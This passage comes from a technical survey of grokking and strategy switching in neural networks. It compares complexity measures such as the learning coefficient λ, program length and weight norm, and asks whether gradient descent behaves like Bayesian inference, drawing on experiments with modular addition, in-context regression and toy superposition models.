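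This is strong evidence against the idea that low rank itself produces generalization, but weaker evidence against a preference for simple solutions, because a network may need spare directions while it learns the rule. Rank is also only one kind of complexity. Mehendale and Chopra found that before the transition, each matrix had to keep 27 to 53 directions or the network's outputs changed noticeably. Afterwards 8 to 13 were enough, and the number fell while test accuracy was rising.

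Weaker penalties on complexity have had mixed effects. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) found in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* that a weak penalty that favors sparse or low-rank weights can induce grokking if a solution with that property generalizes. But in Mehendale and Chopra's feedforward networks, which generalized without any penalty, a low-rank penalty delayed grokking.

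A network can also become simpler without changing its strategy. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily. Both kinds learned the same features, but some of the steady learners could be compressed five times as much as the networks that grokked. Late compression also happens without grokking. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) found that the complexity of the weights fell late in training, both in a network that grokked and in language models with up to a billion weights. In the language models, the fall came as the training loss leveled off.

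### Grokking without weight decay

If pressure toward simplicity drives grokking, removing weight decay should prevent it unless something else supplies that pressure. Removing weight decay does prevent grokking in some networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that their one-layer transformers did not grok without weight decay and showed no sign of forming the circuit for the general rule.

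Some networks grok without weight decay, as one did in Power and colleagues' division run. Mehendale and Chopra trained feedforward networks with squared error, and these reached 95% test accuracy after about 12,700 steps with no weight decay and 13,400 with a weight decay of 0.1. Without weight decay, the networks' effective rank fell by 15% after they generalized, compared with 0.5% at the higher setting. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that generalized without weight decay while their weight norm rose continuously. Grokking therefore doesn't require the weight norm to fall, although another kind of complexity might still have fallen in these networks.

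Weight decay may also help for a reason unrelated to simplicity. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes networks whose outputs grow so large that rounding errors remove the training signal from examples they already answer correctly. Learning then stops before the network generalizes. Weight decay keeps the outputs smaller, so learning can continue. Some unregularized networks may therefore have stayed complex because they had stopped learning. In the same study, feedforward networks that did grok without weight decay concentrated on a few frequencies, much like networks trained with it.

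Weight decay may matter more for keeping a rule than for finding it. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network without weight decay learned to generalize, then lost this ability as its weight norm kept growing. An otherwise identical network with a weight decay of 0.01 reached a stable plateau.

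## Which measure of complexity ranks the strategies correctly?

No single measure ranks the strategies correctly in every experiment. The most principled measure is too hard to compute for a transformer, and those that researchers can compute sometimes rank the strategies differently. A trade-off account subtracts complexity from a log likelihood, so the measure needs compatible units as well as the correct ranking.

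The table compares seven measures of complexity. One not yet discussed is the share of randomly chosen weight settings that compute a given function. Another is Hessian sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upward around a solution.

| Measure | Computable for an ideal strategy? | Depends on the architecture? | Can differ between weights that compute the same function? | Same units as a log likelihood? |
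|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed program length | Yes | No, but it depends on the programming language | No | Yes |
| λ | Only in a few simple architectures | Yes | Not if the weights are merely rescaled, but otherwise yes | Yes, after multiplying by log n |
| Weight norm | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the squared norm stands for a normal prior |
| Bits left after quantizing or pruning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
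| Share of random networks | Only for very small networks | Yes | No | Yes, after taking minus the logarithm |
| Linear mapping number | Yes, from its outputs | Only for hidden layers | Not if it uses only the outputs | No |
| Hessian sharpness | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Weight norm and sharpness can differ greatly between weight settings that compute the same function. In the two-weight network y = abx, if the correct function is y = x, the settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both compute it. The weight norm is 1.4 for the first and 10 for the second. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, the trace of the Hessian, a common measure of sharpness, is 4 for the first and about 200 for the second. λ is 1/2 for both. Cullen and colleagues note that attempts to repair sharpness measures, such as making them insensitive to rescaling within layers, have had limited success.

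Another weakness of the weight norm is that it can fall while the network stores just as much information. DeMoss and colleagues explain this with a single positive weight. If the weight can be as large as r and the network needs it to a precision of δ, it holds log(r/δ) of information. A range of 1 and a precision of 0.001 give about 10 bits. Weight decay can shrink the range to 0.1, but the weight still holds about 10 bits if the network uses it to a precision of 0.0001. DeMoss and colleagues report that their networks did keep fine detail under weight decay.

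### Counting the weights that compute a function

The share of random networks that implement a predictor is the measure closest to what Bayes' rule requires. In the hierarchical model, a predictor's prior probability is the total prior probability of all the weights that implement it. If we draw the random weights from this prior, the total equals the share.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by three weights, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The network copies its input in one of the eight possible settings, when all three weights are 1, and outputs zero in the other seven. The zero function therefore takes 0.19 bits to specify, and the copying function takes 3 bits. *My impression of singular learning theory* describes the theory in similar discrete terms, as a map from parameter settings to functions.

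For a real transformer, the share of random weight settings that produce a given predictor is usually far too small to estimate by sampling. If a predictor has a complexity of 16,000 bits, we would have to draw about 2^16,000 networks to find one example. Program length is a possible substitute if random weights produce simple functions much more often than complex ones. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Joar Skalse, 2023) estimates that the share for a function f is very roughly 2^−K(f), where K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity. The hierarchical model assumes the same prior when its exponent β is 1.

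λ also comes from counting weights, but it describes how quickly their volume shrinks as the tolerated loss ε falls, whereas the share is the volume at one tolerance. The two can give opposite rankings. Suppose solution A has volume ε^(1/2) and solution B has volume 0.001ε^(1/4). B has the lower λ, but A has the larger volume at every tolerance above 10⁻¹². A Bayesian posterior reaches that tolerance only after about a trillion examples. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that such errors can be very large in networks with many weights and finite data.

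### The memorizing predictor with 4, 64 and 1,024 tasks

The table compares program length and λ for the two regression predictors, using the earlier illustrative figures. Each predictor's code compresses to 4,000 bits, and each stored task adds 256 bits to dMMSE. The penalty column uses β = 0.3, and the last column describes the λ estimates of Carroll and colleagues.

| Task diversity D | Program length of dMMSE | Penalty relative to ridge regression | Estimated λ of memorizing networks |
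|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5,024 bits | 0.6 nats | Below that of ridge regression |
| 64 | 20,384 bits | 5.3 nats | Above that of ridge regression |
| 1,024 | 266,144 bits | 21 nats | No memorizing network to measure |

With four tasks, these program lengths make dMMSE the more complex predictor, while λ makes it the simpler one. The actual compressed sizes could still give the same ranking as λ if the code for dMMSE, without its table, were more than 1,024 bits shorter than the code for ridge regression. The difference would have to be about 2,000 to 4,100 bits to move the crossing to between 8 and 16 tasks, roughly where the networks began their detours toward ridge regression.

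Ridge regression requires solving a system of linear equations. This takes one command in PyTorch, and Wurgaft and colleagues left the PyTorch library out of their bundles. A transformer has no such built-in command. If the bundles included the code for solving the equations, ridge regression might become the longer program at low D.

The disagreement has little effect on the predicted behavior with four tasks. A penalty of 0.6 nats gives odds of less than 2 to 1 against memorizing, which the large loss gap would overturn almost immediately. Carroll and colleagues' networks with four tasks or fewer reached their lowest loss on new tasks within 40 steps, which is too early for a two-predictor model to apply.

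With D = 64 tasks, dMMSE is more complex by both measures, but the program gets longer with every added task, whereas the estimated λ stopped rising above 32 tasks. The true λ of a complete memorizer should keep rising. If the network can adjust each of the 8D stored numbers separately, and each adjustment raises the loss quadratically, then each number adds 1/2 to λ, for a total of at least 4D, or 256 with 64 tasks.

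A rough calculation suggests that the sampler may have caused the plateau. With D stored tasks, changing one task affects only 1/D of the sequences, so changing one of its numbers by δ raises the average squared error by about δ²/D. At the setting Carroll and colleagues used, nβ = 30, this lets each stored number drift by about √(D/60), ignoring the extra pull toward the solution. The drift is 0.7 with 32 tasks, 1.0 with 64 and 1.5 with 128. The stored numbers have a typical size of 1, so with 64 tasks the sampler barely distinguishes a stored task from a different one.

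At D = 1,024, both measures without adjustment give penalties thousands of times larger than the 21 nats that the hierarchical model would use with β = 0.3. The table takes 262,144 bits, or about 182,000 nats. The minimum λ of 4,096 gives about 77,000 nats after 154 million sequences, before we subtract the penalty for ridge regression. Much of the difference between the two arises because the table uses 32 bits for each number, while the λ calculation uses about 14.

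Exact Kolmogorov complexity might rank the strategies less accurately than compressed file size. Computers normally generate random numbers by expanding a short seed, so the shortest program for dMMSE could contain the seed and the generator instead of the table, and it would hardly grow with D. A file compressor cannot discover the seed, and a transformer presumably can't either. Compressed size is therefore a poor estimate of Kolmogorov complexity in this case, but it is probably a better guide to what a network has to store.

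### From λ to bits per weight

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ to description length by constructing a two-part code. The sender and receiver agree on a finite set of reference distributions, so that every distribution the network can represent is close to one of them. The sender names the best reference distribution and then uses it to encode the data. Its name is short if many weight settings come close to it:

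$$\text{length of the name} = \log\frac{\text{volume of all weight settings}}{\text{volume of settings within } \varepsilon \text{ of the distribution}}$$

A smaller ε describes the data better but makes the names longer. The best ε is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, because n examples are too few to support finer distinctions. The volume near the true distribution shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so the name takes about λ log n nats. Urdshals and colleagues prove that the extra length over a code that uses the true distribution matches the complexity terms in the free-energy formula, including the one with the multiplicity m. The proof requires that the examples are independent, that the network can represent the true distribution exactly, and that every probability stays above a fixed minimum.

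The theorem shows that λ log n is a code length, but only for a receiver who already knows the architecture. The code gives short descriptions to whatever the architecture represents easily, even if a person would find it complicated. This length therefore differs from program length on an ordinary computer, and the two measures may rank the strategies differently.

Urdshals and colleagues then turn to quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. For a network with d weights, they argue informally that the number of bits per weight needed to keep the extra loss below ε is about

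$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

The argument relies on comparing the volume of one cell of the rounding grid with that of the low-loss region, but a cell can have the same volume as the region without fitting inside it. Suppose the loss is w₁² and w₂ can take any value from −1 to 1. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the low-loss region is a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long. A square cell with the same area has sides of 0.2, so it extends well outside the strip. Ordinary rounding gives every weight the same precision, so it cannot make full use of flat directions.

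Urdshals and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models with snapshots saved throughout training. They rounded the weights of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over a large range of training steps, this number increased linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). Other limits on the loss increase gave similar results. Models with higher λ also tended to compress less under other methods.

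This is useful evidence that λ estimates contain information about large models, whose true λ is unknown. It supports the formula less directly. The formula is linear in the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the experiment found a straight line using the number of levels itself. The two relationships look alike only over a narrow range. A tolerance of 0.5 is also far from the small-ε limit. At 0.5, the formula gives at most half a bit per weight, since λ cannot exceed d/2, but the rounding scheme needs at least three values for each weight.

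λ and the number of levels also both rose during training, and any two measures that do so will tend to correlate across snapshots of one model. A stronger test for strategy switching would be whether the two measures rank a memorizing and a generalizing network with similar losses in the same order.

### The same function with different complexities

λ can also differ between two implementations of one strategy. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, study this possibility for Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. They develop an idea from Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, who treated programs as singular points of a loss function.

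Programs are discrete, so they have no nearby settings whose volume we could measure. Murfet and Troiani create such settings by adding noise. A universal machine, which can run any program, reads the program's instructions from a tape and misreads each one with some probability. These error probabilities are continuous parameters, and an ordinary program is the point where all of them are zero. The loss near that point depends on which reading errors change the program's output.

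Let g_i(x) be the number of single errors in reading position i of the tape that change the output on input x. Up to a constant factor, the curvature of the loss for positions i and j is the average of g_i(x)g_j(x) over the inputs. An instruction gives a flat direction if misreading it never changes the output. If errors in two instructions affect the same inputs in the same proportions, there is a direction in which their effects cancel.

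Murfet and Troiani worked this out for a program that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. They ran it for two steps on the six possible strings of one or two letters. The program has 30 error parameters, but the loss curves upward in only four directions. In 24 of the remaining directions, single errors have no effect on the output. The last two are combinations of errors whose effects cancel, but they require a negative error probability, so no actual noisy program lies along them.

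A program that corrects its own errors can have a lower λ, because single errors no longer change its output. But error correction usually requires extra instructions, so the program would count as more complex if measured by length. When two programs fit the data equally well, the Bayesian posterior eventually favors the one with the lower λ, even if they compute the same function. Program length in the hierarchical model cannot distinguish programs that compute the same function, because it assigns one complexity to each predictor.

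Unused parts of a program often produce flat directions, which is one reason for λ and program length to agree. But this connection depends on which universal machine runs the program. Murfet and Troiani describe a machine that recognizes part of a program and looks up the answer instead of running that part. Errors in the skipped part then have no effect, so the geometry no longer reflects that part's structure. Changing the machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the program. Murfet and Troiani know of no similar result for λ.

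The network architecture plays the role of the universal machine in experiments on strategy switching. An estimate of λ for one memorizing transformer therefore does not establish the complexity of dMMSE in general. Even within one architecture, different weights might implement dMMSE with a lower λ.

### Wider networks

The two main measures seem to change in opposite directions as networks get wider. In Cullen and colleagues' formula, λ rises with the number of hidden neurons until the network can represent every function of its type. But in Wurgaft and colleagues' urn experiments, the fitted penalty on the memorizing predictor fell as width increased.

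These results are compatible because a switch depends on the difference in complexity between two strategies. If extra neurons raise λ from 100 to 150 for ridge regression and from 200 to 220 for dMMSE, both strategies become more complex but the gap shrinks from 100 to 70. A solution that needs only a few distinct neurons can also keep a lower λ in a wider network.

Program length does not change with width, so the hierarchical model has to represent the effect of width through β. Wurgaft and colleagues criticize λ because researchers cannot estimate it for an ideal predictor without choosing an architecture. Program length can be estimated without that choice, but the fitted β differs between architectures, which weakens the measure's main advantage over λ. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that architecture-dependent measures of effective parameters could improve their model.

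### Does a low λ explain generalization?

Skalse's main criticism is that a low λ does not by itself explain why a network performs well on new data. A large network can represent many functions that fit its training data, and most of these functions generalize badly. To explain why training finds one that generalizes well, a theory must show that the network favors the kinds of functions that occur in the world. Skalse argues that singular learning theory shows only that the posterior favors functions the architecture represents with a low λ.

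To illustrate this, he constructed a model with 15 parameters:

$$f(x)=\theta_1+\theta_2\theta_3x+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x^3+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}x^4$$

A constant function and x⁴ both fit the single data point x = 1, y = 1. Skalse claimed that the more complicated solution has the lower λ, because more changes to the parameters leave it unchanged.

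The example does not show this. With one data point, every solution has λ = 1/2, because the data constrain only one combination of the parameters. With enough different inputs to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient adds 1/2, whether or not it is zero, so every solution has λ = 5/2, and the multiplicity favors the constant, with m = 11 compared with 7 for x⁴. The general objection still holds, because the model of Lau and colleagues described earlier assigns a lower λ to a random lookup table than to the identity function.

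In the discussion of Skalse's post, Daniel Murfet agreed that λ and Kolmogorov complexity measure different things. In his account, λ measures how much it takes to refine an almost correct setting within a particular model. He thought the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all. But he said that it only reduces the question of why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data to the question of why λ is low on such data, which it does not answer. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism, and accepted that the reduction was relevant.

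Others defended the theory more strongly. Skalse had said that the theory abstracts away from how parameters map to functions, but Patrick Foré pointed out that λ depends on this map, as well as on the prior and the data. Liam Carroll, the first author of the regression study, considered the polynomial model pathological and expected λ to correlate reasonably well with Kolmogorov complexity in practice. Skalse also expected a correlation in neural networks, but maintained that this is an additional assumption.

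Another commenter sketched a reason for the correlation. If a narrow network generated the data, a wider one has spare neurons that can change without affecting its output, which lowers λ. Cullen and colleagues' formula gives a similar result, since λ typically rises with each distinct neuron needed to compute a function. This argument explains generalization only if small networks are good models of the data we care about.

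The regression experiments are a better example of Skalse's point than his polynomial. With four tasks, the memorizing network has a lower λ than ridge regression but fails on new tasks. This is consistent with Watanabe's theorem, which puts the expected excess loss at about λ/n on new examples from the training distribution. Those examples come from the same four tasks, for which dMMSE is the best predictor. We can't conclude from λ or program length that ridge regression will work on new tasks unless we also assume something about where those tasks come from.

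Description length has a more direct link to performance on unseen examples from the training distribution. DeMoss and colleagues cite a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{K+2\log K+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

K is the description length, here in nats. If we treat the 3,831 training pairs in the earlier modular addition example as a random sample, a rule of 5,000 bits that makes no training errors will have a test error below 67% with 95% confidence. Random guessing is wrong 99% of the time. For a table of 26,100 bits, the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is valid only if we choose the code before seeing the data. Otherwise we could give a very short description to any function that happened to fit.

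### Choosing a measure afterwards

If researchers choose a complexity measure after seeing which strategy a network learned first, they could probably find one that ranks that strategy as simpler, since they have seven measures, several compressors and adjustable sampler settings to choose from. The claim that networks start with simple strategies would then be impossible to refute.

A particular measure of complexity can still fail. The exponent β in the hierarchical model changes the size of the penalty, but no positive β can make a longer program count as simpler than a shorter one. The model failed in three classification maps. Wurgaft and colleagues then adjusted one program's length, so those maps no longer tested the original measure.

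In the most convincing tests, Chen and colleagues (on pentagons and hexagons) and Marty and colleagues (on digit images) measured complexity separately from the switch. Neither test shows that the same measure would work for transformers trained on regression.

A sharper test would change one kind of complexity while keeping the loss gap almost the same. An experimenter could generate 64 tasks from a simple formula that a file compressor can detect, instead of drawing them at random, and spread them out in much the same way. If the table compresses from 16,384 bits to 200, the penalty with β = 0.3 falls from 5.3 nats to about 0.12. With α = 0.5, the hierarchical model then predicts a switch nearly 2,000 times earlier, provided that time is late enough for the model to apply. If the network still stores each task separately, λ should hardly change, and the free-energy account predicts a switch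 at about the same time as before.

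## Does training by gradient descent behave like Bayesian inference?

Gradient descent often finds solutions that have high probability under a Bayesian posterior, but there is little evidence that it switches solutions when the most probable one changes. The trade-off formulas give the probability of each solution after n examples. A network in training has only one setting of its weights at a time, and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

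### Sample size and training time

If every step uses B new examples, the network has seen n = Bt of them after t steps, so a formula in n can also be read as a formula in training time. In grokking, the training set is fixed, so n and the posterior odds stay the same however long training lasts, and something else must cause the switch.

Cullen and colleagues therefore do not treat sample size as training time. They use λ to identify which solution the posterior favors on a given data set, and they treat when training reaches that solution as a separate question about optimization. Carroll and colleagues do apply the formula to training time. They call the unknown principle that would justify this step "dynamic internal model selection".

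Training on fresh data does not remove the difficulty entirely. A posterior depends only on the prior, the model and the data, whereas a trained network also depends on its starting weights, its learning rate and the order of the examples. The posterior also fully reflects every past example, while gradient descent on fresh data uses each example for only one small step.

### Noisy gradient descent as a sampler

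Ordinary training computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples, so every step contains some random error. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, showed how this error can make gradient descent sample approximately from the posterior. With a constant learning rate, the weights move toward a minimum of the loss and then fluctuate around it. Over many steps, their positions form a stable distribution, which resembles the posterior if the learning rate is chosen well.

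A single weight w is enough to show the idea. Suppose the loss near its minimum is ½aw², the learning rate is r, and the gradient on one example has variance c. The cloud then has variance rc/(2Ba), while the posterior after n examples has variance 1/(na). The two match when

$$n = \frac{2B}{rc}$$

With B = 100, r = 0.01 and c = 1, the weights spread out as much as a posterior based on 20,000 examples. Once the weights have settled, more training doesn't narrow their spread, even if every example is new. The equivalent sample size grows only if the experimenter lowers the learning rate or enlarges the batch. This argument gives some support to the idea that gradient descent trades off loss against volume, but none to the idea that the balance shifts as training continues.

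Its assumptions also leave out much of what matters for strategy switching. Mandt and colleagues assume small steps, normally distributed noise that is the same throughout the region, and a bowl-shaped loss with no flat directions. But λ differs from a count of the weights because of flat directions. The analysis also covers only one minimum, so it does not give the odds of one solution over another. Mandt and colleagues say their assumptions often fail in the early search phase, before the weights are close to an optimum.

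*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) considers a loss function with several minima. A sampler that draws from the true posterior visits each minimum with probability proportional to its evidence, meaning its total posterior weight. Gradient descent would do the same if its noise had the right strength and was equal in all directions and at all points.

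Real gradient noise usually differs between directions. If a model matches the distribution that generated its data, the variance of the log-loss gradient in each direction equals the curvature in that direction. If the loss then curves 100 times more strongly in one direction than in another, the posterior spreads ten times as far along the flatter direction, but gradient descent spreads equally far along both. Gradient descent therefore responds less than the posterior does to the extra volume that makes a flat solution simple.

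### A million trained networks

A more direct approach is to train many networks and count how often they learn each function, as Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues did in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In their main experiment, they trained networks on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and stopped training after its first pass through the images with no errors. They defined a network's function as its answers on 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

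Mingard and colleagues trained a million such networks from random starting weights and drew a million functions from an approximate Bayesian posterior. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. Among the most common functions, a function's frequencies in the two samples usually agreed within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only 10⁻³⁰. The mean test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Bayesian draws.

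The correlation also appeared with other architectures, data sets and variants of gradient descent, though it was often weaker. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the bias toward functions that generalize well comes from the network's design, and that gradient descent adds smaller corrections. Joar Skalse, the critic of singular learning theory, was a coauthor.

This is good evidence that gradient descent and Bayesian sampling can favor the same functions, but much weaker evidence about trade-offs that change over time. Every function compared fits the training data perfectly, so the experiment tests which of them is simplest under the prior, not how a learner weighs simplicity against fit. Training also stopped as soon as the networks fitted the data. In grokking experiments, networks at that point have memorized the training set but not yet learned the rule. If the posterior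 already favors the rule by then, gradient descent samples it poorly in those experiments, at the same stage of training that Mingard and colleagues measured.

The Bayesian sample was approximate because it came from a Gaussian process, which describes infinitely wide networks exactly but leaves out much of how finite networks adapt their internal features to a task. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences between Bayesian and trained networks when they sampled the posterior of finite networks directly.

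### Squares, pentagons and hexagons

Chen and colleagues, in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the two kinds of switch in one small network. The posterior's move from pentagons to hexagons as n grew came from this network, whose output is

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The matrix W has two rows and six columns, so each column is an arrow in the plane. Each input has only one nonzero entry, with a size between 0 and 1, so the average loss can be written as an exact formula. Chen and colleagues used this formula to prove that arrangements with the arrows pointing to the corners of certain regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient is zero.

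For six inputs, they describe 18 families of such points. Most are variants of a square that differ in how many of the unused biases are positive and how many corners have a bias so negative that the corresponding output is never active.

The gradient descent experiments used networks trained on 1,000 examples in batches of 20, with a constant learning rate. In one set of runs, the weights started as a square with a little noise added. Fewer than half of the 30 random seeds produced a switch from one critical point to another. A second set of 400 runs started from weights sampled from the posterior for 100 examples. In both sets, the training loss plateaued at the values calculated for the known critical points. Each switch lowered the loss and raised the estimated λ.

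Based on these results, Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. Their calculations support a posterior counterpart for six of the eight such moves they list in their runs. They are inconclusive for the other two, whose counterparts would occur at such small n that slight errors in λ or the constant terms could change the answer.

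The hypothesis allows the two moves to happen at different values of n, and the free-energy formula shows that they can. The table covers three possible moves. Chen and colleagues calculated the first two crossing points, and the third follows from their values for loss, λ and the prior.

| Move | Sample size at which the posterior's preference changes | Seen in training with 1,000 examples? |
|---|---|---|
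| Square with one positive bias to pentagon | About 380 | Yes |
| Pentagon to hexagon | 601 | No |
| Pentagon to pentagon with one positive bias | About 1,600 | Yes |

With 1,000 examples, the formula favors the hexagon over the pentagon by about 1,700 to 1, but no run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. It favors the plain pentagon over the one with a positive bias by about 30 to 1, yet some runs moved from the plain pentagon to the biased one. A particular sample of 1,000 examples could shift these odds somewhat, but the posterior at the actual sample size still poorly predicts what these networks did next.

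The shared critical points are the more solid finding. They shape both the posterior and the training path, because both depend on the same loss surface. The rise in λ is weaker support for a common principle. Gradient descent tends to lower the loss under any theory, and solutions with lower loss in this network generally constrain more of the weights, so λ would tend to rise even if it had no influence on the training path. The λ estimates for the most degenerate squares were also negative, which is impossible for a true λ, although Chen and colleagues trust the order of the estimates.

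### Training that does sample the posterior

Researchers can make training behave like Bayesian inference by changing the training method. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) used Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise of a chosen strength to gradient descent with weight decay. After enough training, the probability that the weights have particular values equals the posterior probability of those values under a normal prior. The noise strength σ² corresponds to the level of measurement noise in the data.

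One of their tasks was to learn a function with a large linear part and a smaller cubic part, both depending on a single direction in the input. The overlap between a hidden neuron's weight vector and that direction shows whether the neuron has learned the relevant feature. The prior favors an overlap of zero, but an overlap near 1 or −1 reduces the remaining error.

As the evidence grows, the theory predicts three phases. In the first, all neurons fluctuate around zero overlap. In the second, a fraction of them sit near 1 or −1 and the rest stay near zero. In the third, all of them have moved away from zero. This is a first-order phase transition, in which two distinct states become equally favorable, as when water vapor condenses. The middle phase corresponds to a mixture of vapor and droplets. It can persist because each neuron that learns the feature reduces the remaining error, so the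 error falls less if another neuron learns it too.

For n examples, input dimension d and N hidden neurons, a single number determines where the transition occurs:

$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4\,d\,N}$$

Here σ_a² sets the scale of the prior on the output weights. Doubling the number of examples has the same effect on u as halving the noise. In the theory, the transition occurs at u ≈ 30.2, which corresponds to σ² = 0.18 for the experiment's base settings of 3,000 examples, 150 input dimensions and 700 neurons. Rubin and colleagues trained an ensemble of 200 networks at each of several scales. As the scale increased, a sharp change appeared at about that noise level.

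This is the clearest case of a trained network following a posterior through an abrupt change. It also shows what the Gaussian process used by Mingard and colleagues can miss. Rubin and colleagues estimate that an infinitely wide network would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, but these networks began to learn it with 3,000.

The result explains less about grokking as a delay, because the theory describes networks that have finished settling and does not include training time. Rubin and colleagues use the word "grokking" for a transition that occurs as the amount of data, the noise or the width changes. For modular addition, they solved equations for a network that sees every possible pair, which leaves no unseen pairs to generalize to. They also approximate sums over training examples by averages over the whole distribution, which they acknowledge removes the gap between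 training and test performance.

### Changing the data to change the winner

If λ influences which solution training finds, changing λ should change the outcome. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to change λ by altering the training data. They trained transformers to decide whether a string of parentheses was properly nested, but left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly, one that checks the nesting and one that only compares the two counts.

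With no loss gap, the free-energy formula leaves only λ and the smaller terms to decide between the rules. Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training string would change λ for networks that had learned either rule. They then created two kinds of string, which both rules reject:

- **Almost nested** strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. They should raise λ for the nesting rule and so favor counting.
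- **Almost equal** strings have two parentheses too many of one kind, and the running count of opening minus closing parentheses is mostly below zero. They should raise λ for the counting rule and so favor nesting.

They trained 100 networks on each data set and tested them on the excluded strings, which only the nesting rule classifies correctly. Mean accuracy was 0.310 with the original data. It fell to 0.004 with almost nested strings, where all 100 networks learned to count, and rose to 0.497 with almost equal strings.

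Estimates of λ on the new data confirmed the first mechanism. Almost nested strings raised λ for the nesting networks and barely changed it for the counting networks. Almost equal strings lowered λ for both kinds of network, but more for the nesting ones, so the difference in λ moved in the intended direction, though not by the intended mechanism.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that controlled changes to the training data would give the strongest evidence about how data produce capabilities. By that standard, Wang and Murfet have causal evidence that these strings affect which rule a network learns. Their evidence that the effect runs through λ is weaker, because the added strings also change the gradients from the first training step onward.

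A difference in learning speed could produce the same results, because networks might learn whichever clue, order or total, the extra strings make easier to learn. In an almost nested string, the running count drops below zero only at the end, so order adds little information beyond the total. In an almost equal string, the count is below zero for much of the string, so order is a useful clue.

The outcome on the original data also fits poorly with exact posterior sampling. At equal loss, a difference of Δλ gives odds of about n^Δλ, so with 100,000 training strings a difference of 1 would give odds of 100,000 to 1. Judging by their mean accuracy, the networks split only about 2 to 1 in favor of counting. For a split this even, the two values of λ would have to be within about 0.07 of each other, unless the constant terms happened to cancel the difference. Random starting weights are a more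 natural explanation. Wang and Murfet describe the link between gradient descent and the posterior as a hypothesis.

A better test would produce several values of Δλ, keep early learning speeds as similar as possible, and check whether the share of networks using each rule changes by the predicted amount.

### Barriers and starting points

Even a perfect sampler takes time to reach the region with the most posterior probability. If a barrier of higher loss separates two solutions, the noise has to push the weights over it. Mandt and colleagues cite the classical result that the time to escape typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. In the one-weight comparison, the exponent is roughly the equivalent sample size multiplied by the barrier's height in nats per example. With an equivalent sample size of 20,000, a barrier of 0.0005 nats multiplies the escape time by about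 22,000, and a barrier of 0.001 nats multiplies it by about 485 million.

More evidence therefore strengthens the posterior's preference for the more accurate solution, but it also makes the barrier harder to cross. Lowering the learning rate does the same, which may be one reason annealing seemed to lose its benefit in the longest urn runs.

If the posterior favors the rule from the start, slow movement toward it could explain the delay in grokking. A long, gently sloping path would take time to cross even without a barrier.

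Conversely, a network may visit a region first because it is easy to reach from the starting weights, even if that region has almost no posterior probability. Networks may approach ridge regression early for this reason, since in Carroll and colleagues' run with 32 tasks the network kept moving toward it long after the two-term formula favored dMMSE.

Training the same network from different starting weights helps to separate which solution the posterior favors from which solution training can reach, because the posterior does not depend on the starting weights. The outcome of training did depend on them in Varma and colleagues' modular addition experiments, where networks that began with the rule needed far fewer training pairs than a network trained from scratch to reach the same test accuracy. Training from at least one of the two starting points therefore did not reach the solution that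 the posterior would favor.

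## Can the switch be explained without competing strategies?

The switch can be explained without competing strategies for in-context linear regression. Turnbull and Simon show that ridge regression is approximately a partly learned version of dMMSE. In their account, a network has the same target throughout training and learns the simplest parts of that target first. It handles new tasks well while it knows only those parts, so generalization is a stage of underfitting. The theory covers kernel regression, and experiments suggest that part of it also applies to transformers.

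### The order in which a kernel learns

Unlike a neural network, kernel regression uses only features fixed in advance. These features determine the kernel K(z, z′), which measures the similarity between two contexts, each written as a single vector.

Any target function splits into components called the kernel's eigenfunctions, each of which has an eigenvalue. Kernel regression needs few examples to learn a component with a large eigenvalue and many to learn one with a small eigenvalue. To find the order, Turnbull and Simon approximate the kernel by a power series:

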